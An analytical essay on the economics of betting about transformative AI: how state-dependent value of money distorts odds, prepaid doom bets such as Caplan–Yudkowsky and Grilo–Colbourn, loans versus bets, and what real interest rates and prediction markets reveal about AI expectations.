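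Changing how people are asked for their odds doesn't solve this problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three methods. The first offers people a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance. The second, a scoring rule, pays them according to how close their stated probability was to what happened. The third asks them to price a note that pays out if the event happens. If people have no other stake in the event, the first method reveals their true belief at any size of prize, and the other two do so as the payments shrink towards zero. If they do have another stake, and the value they place on extra money depends on their wealth, all three methods can give the wrong probability.

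Occasionally an observer can detect the distortion by changing the size of the prize. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a Mr Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He puts the chances at 50–50, and would become much more cautious about money if she died. He must choose between a prize paid if she dies and the same prize paid if another event happens, which he thinks is only 10 per cent likely and which can happen only if she lives. When the prize is $100, he bets on the 10 per cent event. When it is $9, he bets on her death. No single set of beliefs explains both choices if money is worth the same to him either way, so the observer knows that something is wrong. But if her death exactly halved the value of money to him at every stake, his bets would look consistent and the observer would miss the distortion.

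Baccelli concludes that the observer has to use something besides choices, such as what people say they would prefer in hypothetical situations. That is a concession for economists, who like to infer preferences from behaviour. It is less of a problem for Ada and Ben, who can talk to each other.

### Does it matter what anyone really believes?

The decision theorist Robert Nau, in *Research Summary*, accepts all of this but denies that it is a problem. People's betting rates are proportional to their probability for each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar to them in that outcome. Finance calls these rates risk-neutral probabilities, and Nau argues that they contain everything a person needs to decide what to do. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (1995) explains why. Bets on events reveal people's beliefs, distorted by the value of money. Other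 small gambles reveal how much people value the results of their decisions, distorted in the opposite way, so the distortions cancel when the two are combined.

Suppose Ada believes 30 per cent, has an *r* of 2, and is wondering whether to retrain as an electrician. Retraining would be worth $5,000 to her if the trigger happens, and would leave her $1,000 worse off if it doesn't. Using her betting rate of 46 per cent, she gets

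0.4615 × 5,000 − 0.5385 × 1,000 ≈ $1,770.

Using her actual belief and counting each dollar after the trigger double, she gets

0.3 × 2 × 5,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = $2,300.

The second figure is 1.3 times the first because it uses a different unit, but the two always have the same sign. Ada should retrain, and she can work that out without separating her belief from her need for money.

*Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (Nau 2025) extends the point to markets. Traders keep buying and selling until their betting rates agree, so the market price needn't match anyone's belief, or even the average belief. Someone who has already traded as much as she wants on a prediction market will therefore price one more small bet at the market rate, whatever she thinks will happen.

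This is a good answer for Ada but not for someone trying to learn from her. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor wants her actual belief for a decision of his own, whether or not she plans to buy a house. Most people who read about bets on AI are in the investor's position. If Ada bets at 46 per cent because she is afraid of losing her job, and a reader with a secure pension takes this as her forecast, the reader will overestimate the risk by half. So Nau's view is right for bets made for profit or protection, but not for bets meant to inform others.

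### What a dollar will be worth

Economists often summarise how fast the value of money falls as people get richer in a single number, γ, called risk aversion. If the trigger multiplies someone's spending by *c*, then

*r* = *c*^(−γ).

The logarithmic utility used earlier for large stakes has a γ of 1. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses 4. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and its figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. In the main case, a sudden jump in AI productivity raises total consumption by half, but the typical household's share falls by half. The household then spends 25 per cent less, so its *r* is about 3.2. If it had kept its share, it would have spent 50 per cent more and its *r* would have been about 0.2.

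In the paper's more extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was, so its spending halves. If the government then takes 30 per cent of what the owners of AI consume and gives it to households, wasting 27 per cent of the money in the transfer, the household spends 3.5 times as much as before.

The next table gives Ada's fair price in each case. She believes 30 per cent throughout.

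| After the trigger | Ada's spending | Fair price if γ = 1 | Fair price if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, no redistribution | × 0.5 | 46% | 87% |
| 50% growth, her share halves | × 0.75 | 36% | 58% |
| 50% growth, she keeps her share | × 1.5 | 22% | 8% |
| Tenfold growth, redistribution | × 3.5 | 11% | 0.3% |

The top and bottom rows have the same technology and growth and differ only in tax policy. Ada's *r* therefore depends on what she expects governments to do with the money as well as what she expects AI to do.

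Milder growth matters too. Moll and Imas's baseline was 4 to 5 per cent growth a year. Ten years at 4.5 per cent instead of 2 would make people about 27 per cent richer, which gives an *r* of roughly 0.8 if γ is 1 and 0.4 if γ is 4.

The case for an *r* above 1 usually starts with wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes an economy where AGI systems add capable workers much faster than the supply of factories, roads and other physical capital grows. Each extra worker then adds less output than the last, and human wages crash. If companies can build factories almost as fast as they can copy AI workers, wages may hold up for much longer. Even if wages crash, a retired couple living on dividends might do very well.

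A dollar could also be worth more because capital earns more. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI makes capital a general substitute for labour, so money will buy results more easily than ever while people's own work gives them less and less influence. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect their wealth when transformative AI arrives to determine how much AI labour they control. They save heavily to get ahead of each other, but their relative shares don't change. One-year interest rates in the model rise to 9.85 or 16.34 per cent, depending on whose forecast of AI the households believe, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition.

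This works for a bettor only if the payment arrives before AI labour is shared out, because a payment that comes a year later can buy only what is left. It also depends on wealth determining who gets AI labour, and governments might share it out in some other way.

Many commenters on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objected that if humans stay in control and AI makes goods extremely cheap, people will be able to live comfortably on tiny savings, or none. One asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replied that the difference would matter a great deal if owning the whole planet let someone live twice as long. A third expected people to spend money on making themselves more intelligent and energetic, which even billionaires can't do today.

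The disagreement is largely about what people want. Someone who wants a nice house and time with their family should expect a low *r* in a rich world, but someone who wants to live for ten thousand years or decide what happens to distant galaxies may never run out of uses for money.

For a donor who wants to make AI safer, *r* is low if the trigger comes after the point of no return, even if money still buys plenty of other things. For other charitable causes, *r* can be high. A food bank needs donations more when unemployment is 10 per cent than when it is 4 per cent, so a bettor who has promised their winnings to a food bank should use its *r* instead of their own.

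Since nobody knows which of these worlds will follow the trigger, *r* has to be an average. Suppose Ada thinks that, if the trigger happens, there is a 50 per cent chance of abundance with an *r* of 0.2, a 30 per cent chance that she loses income and has an *r* of 3.2, and a 20 per cent chance that she is dead. Her average is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.06.

She can therefore bet at almost the plain odds, although a dollar wouldn't have its ordinary value in any of the three worlds. Nine-tenths of the total comes from the world where she is poor, so people who are mostly optimistic about AI can still have an *r* near 1.

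These weights depend on the wording of the trigger, so a bettor should estimate *r* for each bet rather than use one value for "AI". Unemployment above 8 per cent would make lost wages much more likely, and a bettor who depends on a salary should usually assume an *r* above 1. A 30 per cent jump in world output suggests abundance and a lower *r*.

### Hedges and doubled risks

The translator in the first section gave mass unemployment from AI a 15 per cent chance and took a bet that broke even at 20. With an *r* of 3.2, her fair price is about 36 per cent, well above the break-even point. Suppose her counterparty is an engineer who owns a lot of shares in AI companies, also puts the chance at 15 per cent, and has an *r* of 0.2. His fair price is about 3 per cent. She risks $100 and he risks $400. The bet makes both of them better off, even though they agree on the probability, because it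 pays her when she has lost her income and he is rich.

The same bet becomes dangerous if they swap sides, because the translator would owe $400 just as she was losing work, and the engineer would win money he hardly needed. People can easily make this mistake because they tend to bet on what they say in public. A writer who thinks AI will never replace writers may be keen to bet on it, but if he is wrong, he will lose the bet and his income together. He is also more likely to default, a risk his counterparty should consider.

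Someone can have a low *r* even when a bet wouldn't add to their risk. The engineer's *r* is low because he would be rich, but a safety donor's may be low because the money would come too late for her to use, even if she were poor. Switching sides wouldn't make the bet insurance for her cause.

For anyone who wants protection against AI, buying shares is an alternative worth comparing with a private bet. In Chen's model, investors who fear displacement buy AI shares as partial insurance, which pushes up the price. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a productivity jump, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If a jump has a one in five chance of causing extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares can't insure anyone against extinction. High prices for AI shares therefore don't prove that investors think a jump is likely.

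Shares are easier to sell than a bet and don't depend on Ben's honesty. But in the model the household can't fully insure itself with shares, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI wealth privately and some of the companies don't exist yet. A bet on unemployment or wages pays out no matter who ends up with the profits. Most AI bets would provide very little insurance, though, since it would take a great many $400 bets to replace a translator's salary.

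### Changing what the winner receives

The most common remedy is to set stakes in index-fund units. If the trigger multiplies both the index and the winner's spending by *k*, each unit pays *k* times as many dollars, and each dollar is worth *k*^(−γ) times as much. A unit is then worth *k*^(1−γ) times as much as it would be without the trigger. If γ is 1, the trigger doesn't change the unit's value. If γ is 4 and *k* is 1.5, the unit keeps about 0.3 of its value, which is better than the 0.2 a dollar keeps but still far below 1.

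The remedy can also overcorrect. If the index rises by half while the winner's spending falls by a quarter, a unit is worth about 4.7 times as much to the winner as before, compared with 3.2 times for a dollar. This benefits a translator who bets on the trigger, but a sceptical writer who owes index units will see his debt grow by half just as his income shrinks. He should cap the debt in dollars, or buy the units at the start and set them aside.

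The choice of asset also matters. One commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* thought a nuclear power station that supplies AI systems would hold its value much better than ordinary money, provided its owners were allowed to keep the station.

Another way is to stake a share of net worth. Someone suggested to Kokotajlo a bet in which one side would pay 1 per cent of its net worth if it lost and the other side 2 per cent. If everybody gets richer together, this works much like an index fund. But the payment comes from the loser's wealth, so the winner gets nothing if the loser is bankrupt. Index units are also simpler, because a bet on net worth would require the parties to value each other's houses and private companies, and would give the loser a strong incentive to give money to relatives shortly before settlement.

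Kokotajlo had proposed some stakes that weren't money. Besides the trade in effort, he offered to pay people who expected AI later than he did. In return, they would promise that if they later came to agree with him, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. He also suggested paying for a two-hour recorded conversation about timelines, with a coupon for a second one that he could use at any time.

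A platform may be worth more to a campaigner than cash, particularly if people start to take AI seriously while there is still time to act. Kokotajlo himself saw that the other person decides whether they have changed their mind, and has an incentive to decide that they haven't. An early public trigger, such as a particular test result, would fix this weakness. Stakes like these also have their own *r*, since an hour of a researcher's time is worth much less once AI can do the research. Because a platform has no market price, onlookers can't work out the odds. It seems best to treat these bets as useful trades between people who already respect each other, and not as a way to measure what anyone believes.

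### Getting at the belief itself

Economists can remove ordinary risk aversion from a bet by paying in lottery tickets. Suppose each ticket gives a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 prize. Ten tickets are exactly ten times as good as one because they make the same prize ten times as likely, so a bettor has no reason to be more careful with many tickets than with a few. But tickets don't correct for a change in what money is worth, because if the $10,000 is worth a fifth as much after the trigger, each ticket is also worth a fifth as much.

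To deal with this, Robin Hanson proposed that people first play an insurance game, before they have any relevant information. Afterwards they would act as if a ticket were worth the same to them whatever happened, so scoring rules paid in tickets could reveal what they had learned. It is too late for Ada and Ben to play such a game, because they have been reading about AI for years. The method also requires players to start from the same known probabilities, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about those too.

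Tsakas's more practical method is to ask about something other than the event itself. In his main example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and she privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery wouldn't accurately reflect that estimate. Instead, someone tells her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The researcher then asks her how likely it is that the doctor was a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't.

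She can bet on each answer without distortion because her husband's condition is the same whether she wins or loses. If he has recovered, a dollar won and a dollar lost are worth the same to her, and she no longer cares whether the doctor was any good.

The arithmetic works just as well for the trigger. Suppose a forecast that it will happen is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. Ada says that the chance it came from a charlatan is 33.3 per cent if the trigger happens and 63.6 per cent if it doesn't. Call her overall probability of the trigger, after hearing the forecast, *x*. Her answers have to average out to 50 per cent, so

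0.333*x* + 0.636(1 − *x*) = 0.5,

and *x* is 45 per cent. Her probability if the forecast is worthless, which is what she believed before she heard it, is then 0.333 × 0.45/0.5, or 30 per cent. Her *r* never comes into it.

However, the method magnifies small mistakes. If Ada says 36.3 per cent instead of 33.3 in her first answer, the result is about 36 per cent instead of 30. She also has to believe the 50 per cent figure, and somebody has to find a forecaster whose word would change her mind. The method fails for extinction, since no bet is worth anything to her in that world. It would suit a well-run survey of AI researchers better than a wager between two people. It still improves on some earlier methods, which Tsakas says approach the true belief only as the payments grow without limit. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory assumed that the event does not change what money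 is worth, had admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

For most private bets the best remedy is much duller. Each side publishes its probability and its *r* next to the odds. Suppose Ada states 30 per cent and 0.2, and Ben states 5 per cent and 1. Their fair prices are 7.9 and 5 per cent, so they could agree on 15 to 1, with $100 from Ada against $1,500 from Ben. In plain dollars Ada expects to gain $380, which looks absurdly generous. Counting each dollar after the trigger as 20 cents, she expects to gain

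0.3 × 0.2 × 1,500 − 0.7 × 100 = $20.

Ben also expects to gain $20. A reader needs all the numbers to learn Ada's estimate of the chance, because the odds alone show only that it is above 6.25 per cent.

Ada could invent a low *r* to get better odds or to avoid betting at all. Ben can test her by asking whether she would take the other side. If 7.9 per cent is really her fair price, she should be willing to bet against the trigger at 10 per cent, even though she thinks it is 30 per cent likely. Ben won't want that bet, but a friend of Ada's who shares her forecast and has an ordinary *r* would want to take it. If she refuses to bet with the friend, she probably understated her *r*.

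## Paying before the outcome is known

Money is worthless to a pessimist after extinction, so a prepaid bet pays the pessimist at the start. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by the end date, the pessimist repays R times the original sum, adjusted for inflation. If R is 2, for example, the pessimist repays twice the buying power of the money they received.

In a 2012 post for Econlib, the economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested that a pessimist who received $1 should promise to repay $2 after twelve years with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. These amounts imply annual interest rates of 5.9 and 12.2 per cent, so lacking collateral roughly doubles the rate.

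The three best-known prepaid bets on AI all have an R of 2. They look alike until the waiting time comes in. If the pessimist repays after T years, the yearly real interest rate is

R^(1/T) − 1.

| Bet | Optimist pays | Pessimist repays, plus inflation | Years | Yearly real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% |
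| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 | 19% or more |

Caplan calls the 2026 bet a much better deal for him than the first, because he will double his money in under four years. He adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### What each side has to believe

The optimist could have invested the money instead. If it would have earned a real return of *g* a year, each dollar would have grown to (1 + *g*)^T. The bet returns R dollars, but only if the pessimist pays, so the optimist needs the probability of repayment to be at least

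(1 + *g*)^T / R.

Grilo worked this out before he sent any money. He keeps his savings in a global share fund and assumes a real return of 5 per cent a year, which turns €1 into about €1.20 over 3.67 years. To match the fund, he needed a repayment probability of 1.20/2, or 60 per cent. He expected to receive 90 per cent of what Colbourn had promised, which would turn his €10,000 into €18,000 on average, a real return of about 17 per cent a year.

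Grilo's bet and his shares would both be worthless after an extinction, so to choose between them he needs to consider only the futures in which people survive, and whether Colbourn would pay in those futures. An investor who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent could reasonably make the same choice, although they might prefer to spend the money at once and hold neither. The optimist in a prepaid bet is therefore mostly judging the pessimist's honesty and finances.

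The pessimist's calculation does depend on extinction. Call its probability *d*, and assume that the pessimist will certainly repay if people survive. A dollar received now is worth (1 + *g*)^T dollars at the end date, and the expected repayment is R(1 − *d*). The pessimist gains if

*d* > 1 − (1 + *g*)^T / R,

which for Colbourn means a probability above 40 per cent. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo gives a rougher version that leaves out interest. Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50 per cent, and €10,000 now minus half of €20,000 is nothing.

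The next table uses a 5 per cent return for all three bets and a four-year term for the last. Its final column shows the pessimist's threshold as a constant yearly risk.

| Bet | Repayment probability the optimist needs | Extinction probability the pessimist needs | The same as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 94% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | 61% | 39% | 12% |

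Someone who thought AI had a one in two hundred chance of ending the world each year could have taken Yudkowsky's side in 2017 and expected to break even. Breaking even on Colbourn's side requires a much higher estimate of that risk. Caplan's first bet left him little margin if he would otherwise have held shares, because he had to be 94 per cent sure of collecting. If he would otherwise have held a safe bond that paid 1 per cent after inflation, 57 per cent would have been enough.

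The same formulas give the range of multiples that two people can agree on. Grilo, who expected 90 per cent of the money, would have broken even at an R of 1.20/0.9, or about 1.33. Colbourn, who put that share at 50 per cent, would have broken even at 1.20/0.5, or 2.4. Any R in between suited both, and they settled much nearer to Colbourn's limit. Colbourn could probably have bargained for a lower multiple, because several commenters offered to take Grilo's side, one of them for up to six figures, while another wondered whether anybody wanted to join Colbourn's.

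### A loan is a bet on the end of the world too

When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from ordinary borrowing. He hinted that a homeowner also wouldn't have to repay a mortgage if the world ended.

It's a very good question. Suppose the pessimist can borrow at a yearly rate of *i* and repay everything on the end date. If the world ends, the pessimist owes nothing on either the loan or the bet. If it survives, each borrowed dollar costs (1 + *i*)^T and each dollar from the bet costs R. The loan is better whenever

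(1 + *i*)^T < R,

and *d* has dropped out. A person who is 99 per cent sure of doom and a person who thinks it absurd should both choose whichever is cheaper. *Loans are bets on doom* makes the comparison with $100 now for $200 in ten years, which is a loan at 7.18 per cent with all the interest left to the end.

Banks usually quote interest rates that include inflation, so Yudkowsky's real rate of 5.5 per cent has to be adjusted before it is compared with theirs. If prices rise 2 per cent a year, it is equivalent to a quoted rate of about 7.6 per cent. If he had borrowed $100 from a bank at 6 per cent, he would owe $213 in 2030, whereas he would owe Caplan about $259.

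Colbourn's alternatives cost more than a bank loan but less than the bet. He told commenters he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, though the rate might go above 15. The next table shows what each way of raising €10,000 in 2024 would cost him in January 2028 if people survive, assuming 3 per cent inflation; every figure is zero if they don't.

| Source of €10,000 | Cost in January 2028 |
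|---|---|
| His own savings, if they would have earned 5% after inflation | €13,300 |
| A crypto loan at 10% | €14,200 |
| A crypto loan at 15% | €16,700 |
| The bet with Grilo | €22,300 |

One commenter concluded that Colbourn had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed the same amount and paid back about 15,000 in four years.

I think that is a little unfair to him, because the loans weren't the same product.

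A crypto lender holds the borrower's coins as collateral and can sell them if the price falls far enough, possibly at the worst moment for the borrower. Grilo held no collateral from Colbourn and had no right to demand early repayment, and some of the extra interest paid for these easier terms.

Most ordinary loans also don't match the bet, because repayment starts at once. A four-year personal loan of €10,000 at 12 per cent has monthly instalments of about €263. If the world ends after three years, the borrower has already repaid nearly €9,500 and gains very little from the cancelled debt. The loan that matches a prepaid bet is a balloon loan, on which the borrower pays nothing until the end. *Loans are bets on doom* notes that lenders usually want land as security for these loans, and that fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis.

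Grilo agreed that a pessimist should take cheaper loans first, but he didn't think this was a reason to refuse a profitable bet. He argued that anyone who turns one down because loans are cheaper should be seeking more loans, until the next loan costs as much as the best bet on offer, and should then use both. This is right in principle, but few people borrow so much that 21 per cent looks attractive.

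### Money the pessimist has to keep

The cheapest source in the table is the pessimist's own savings. But commenters on Grilo's post credited Yudkowsky with the objection that a pessimist who sets aside the money for repayment can't spend it before the end, and so gains nothing from the bet.

Suppose Ada has €20,000 and takes Colbourn's terms. To reassure the optimist, she locks up the whole €20,000 in a share fund until 2028. She could instead spend €10,000 of her own money and invest the rest in the same fund.

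| Ada's choice | If the world ends | If it survives, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet and locks up €20,000 | She has spent €10,000 | She has €4,000 left |
| Spends €10,000 of her own | She has spent €10,000 | She has €12,000 left |

The bet leaves her €8,000 worse off if people survive and no better off if they don't, however likely she thinks extinction is. To gain from a prepaid bet, she has to repay out of something she couldn't have spent before extinction, such as future wages or a pension she can't draw yet. A home also works because, as one of Jones's readers pointed out, someone who mortgages a house has the money and can still live there before the apocalypse.

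Unfortunately, the optimist would feel safest with exactly the locked-up money that makes the bet pointless for Ada.

Colbourn answered that he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, because he gave humanity roughly even chances of lasting more than five years. That explains how he could pay in 2028, but not why he would pay 21 per cent for Grilo's money instead of spending his own. His better answer was that he expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double in value if the world survived, so spending €10,000 of them would cost him more than €20,000 later. But anyone with such high hopes for his investments would expect to gain from the bet even if he thought extinction was impossible, so Colbourn's acceptance is evidence of those hopes as well as of his fear of extinction.

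### What an acceptance or a refusal reveals

Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the 2017 bet as a firm statement of belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. The joke behind the bet was that Caplan's talent for winning bets and Yudkowsky's for losing them would together save the world, and the terms required Caplan to mention this in his announcement. One reader complained that $100 over thirteen years was too little to signal sincerity about anything.

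The obvious advantage of a bet over a loan is publicity. Sumner suggested this as a possible answer to his own question, since two prominent people were going on record. Colbourn thought a small bet would have had little effect because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He agreed to pay about €8,100 more if people survived than he would have paid on a crypto loan at 10 per cent, or roughly €4,000 more on average if the chance of survival was one half. This doesn't seem an outrageous price for a campaigner who also avoided putting up any coins as collateral.

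Accepting the bet is good evidence that someone holds a gloomy forecast only if they had no cheaper way to raise money and weren't seeking attention. Refusing it is even weaker evidence about their forecast, because a convinced pessimist with a good credit rating should refuse and borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

Caplan argues more broadly that "AI doomers" would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the final years if they took their own view seriously, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The argument has some force, but how much depends on the odds of extinction and the interest rate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent over ten years faces a yearly risk of about 3.5 per cent. If they could otherwise earn 5 per cent, borrowing makes sense up to a real rate of about 8.8 per cent. They should want the longest and largest mortgage available, but should still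 avoid credit card debt. Many pessimists also hope to prevent the disaster, and they would have to repay their debts if they succeeded.

Ada's pension contributions would be better evidence of what she expected than her decision to accept or refuse a prepaid bet.

### If everybody borrowed

Extinction risk did not affect Grilo's choice between two investments, but it strongly affects the choice between investing and spending. If millions of people expected the world to end soon, they would save less and try to borrow more, and lenders could charge higher rates. The same would happen if they expected to be rich soon, because they would have little reason to go without today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that long-term real interest rates can be used to forecast transformative AI.

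Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth rate.

Here ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. As before, γ measures how fast money loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. With growth at 2 per cent, a yearly extinction risk of 10 per cent would raise the rate from 3 to about 14 per cent.

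Actual rates were far below this. In a blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. In 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4 per cent, so buyers who held it to maturity would lose money after inflation. According to the post, either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they are badly wrong and anyone who recognises this can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise.

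The argument holds only if rates follow expected growth in practice, and earlier studies had found only a weak link. Chow and colleagues attribute this to poor measures of expected inflation, so they use inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by higher growth over the next ten years, and in the United States and Britain over longer periods too. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. However, the bond data cover only two or three decades, and rates and growth both change slowly, so hundreds of data points may amount to a handful of independent observations.

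There is no such record for extinction, and the evidence comes from people who learn something new about how long they are likely to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that arguments about AI change how much anyone saves.

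### What bonds have done since

Real rates have risen considerably since that post. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. But he thought it was within the normal range and that monetary policy probably explained most of the rise. He said rates are strong evidence only against something like 30 per cent growth in the next decade or so. Growth of 5 per cent would be astounding, in his view, but hard to detect in rates.

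In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how interest rates on US government bonds moved around the release of major AI models. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Rates fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple theory implies that impressive models should push rates up.

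To separate good news from disappointments, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The fall in rates was concentrated in the 17 cases where the date moved earlier. In the other 13, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern holds when any single release is removed, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing two or three releases can make it statistically insignificant. Oddly, the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, did not clearly react to the same releases.

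Read literally, the standard model implies that the average release made investors expect slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or a smaller yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. Across 30 releases those would add up to 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

- AI may move wealth to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.
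- The rich may save most of what they gain from AI, which increases the supply of money for lending.
- Faster growth may make the US government more likely to honour its debts. The price of insurance against a US default barely moved, though, which counts against this one.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI could account for the general rise in rates. They used four estimates of the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since its low in 2020 or 2021. Over the three-day windows around 26 model releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained around a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle. The three-day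 windows would miss what investors learn about AI on other days. Still, higher rates are not proof that the bond market now expects transformative AI.

Theory is no longer much help in predicting whether interest rates will rise or fall, either. In a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households race to save and rates rise steeply. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means that people can later buy treatments or experiences that don't exist yet, they may want to save for them, even though they expect to be richer.

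The low interest rates of 2022 were thus reasonable evidence that most savers didn't expect extinction or shared abundance soon, but poor evidence about whether they expected an AI boom that would enrich some people and frighten the rest.

### Betting that rates will rise

In their post, Chow and colleagues recommend that anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than the market does either borrow now or bet on higher interest rates. Only the bet on rates depends on other investors coming to share that expectation.

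A bet on higher interest rates makes money when savers change their behaviour. If they notice nothing until AI has already transformed the world, the profit comes too late to use or never comes. Even a very rich investor who privately expected doom couldn't spend enough to move the world's interest rates. That would take millions of savers, who may be slow to notice. Defenders of the trade reply that bond traders are unlikely to be the last to notice if AI disrupts whole professions.

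Suppose Ada sells short $10,000 of 30-year inflation-linked bonds that pay everything at maturity, at a real rate of 2.75 per cent. She borrows the bonds, sells them and must buy them back later. If the rate soon rises by three percentage points, the bonds' price falls by about 58 per cent and she gains about $5,800. If the rate doesn't change for five years, she loses about $1,450, ignoring any interest on the money from the sale.

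She thinks transformative AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within those five years. Call *w* the chance that, if it does, savers notice early enough for her to enjoy the profit. If they notice too late, her loss doesn't matter to her, because money is useless by then. On average she gains

0.5*w* × 5,800 − 0.5 × 1,450,

which is zero when *w* is 25 per cent. The critics are therefore right that the trade is largely a bet on when other people will change their minds, but Ada doesn't need to be very confident about them. She does need to satisfy her broker, who will want security for the borrowed bonds, and she can't spend that money while the trade is open.

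Someone who borrows at a fixed rate does not have to wait like this. Ada can spend the money this year and benefit if she is right, even if every other saver keeps thinking she is wrong.

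## Keeping a bet worthwhile over many years

A bet that makes money can still be a poor investment if it takes years to pay out. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 60 per cent likely expects to gain 10 cents, or 20 per cent of what she paid. That is an excellent return if the market settles next week, but over five years it is only about 3.7 per cent a year, less than she would earn from a safe bond that pays 4 per cent.

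This long-horizon problem arises because exchanges take the full stake from both sides at the start. Ada and Ben, who bet $100 against $400 on a trigger by 2033, can avoid it by promising to pay instead of depositing their stakes. Each then keeps the money invested until the bet settles, and the break-even probability stays at 20 per cent.

If Ada and Ben don't trust each other and leave the $500 in cash with a third party for seven years, they lose the returns they could have earned elsewhere. At 5 per cent a year, Ada's $100 would have grown to $141, so she now needs a 28 per cent chance of winning the $500 to break even. Ben's $400 would have grown to $563, which is more than the whole pot, so he would do better not to bet even if he were certain to win.

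Changing the odds can't rescue this bet. Each side must expect to get back at least what its own stake would have earned, and adding those two conditions together gives

Ada's probability − Ben's probability > (1 + *g*)^T − 1,

where *g* is the yearly return elsewhere and T is the number of years. Over seven years at 5 per cent, their probabilities would have to differ by 41 percentage points. Ada believes 30 per cent and Ben believes 5, so they can lock up cash for about four and a half years at most.

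### Prices that lean toward 50 per cent

A long wait also distorts the price on an exchange. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* attributes this to the two sides putting different amounts at risk.

If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 22 per cent likely expects to gain 2 cents, a return of 10 per cent. A trader who thinks it is 18 per cent likely must put up 80 cents to bet against it for the same expected gain, a return of 2.5 per cent. If both could earn 5 per cent elsewhere before the market settles, only the first will trade. Buyers then outnumber sellers, and the price rises above what traders on average believe. The opposite happens at 80 cents, so long waits push low prices up and high prices down, toward 50 per cent.

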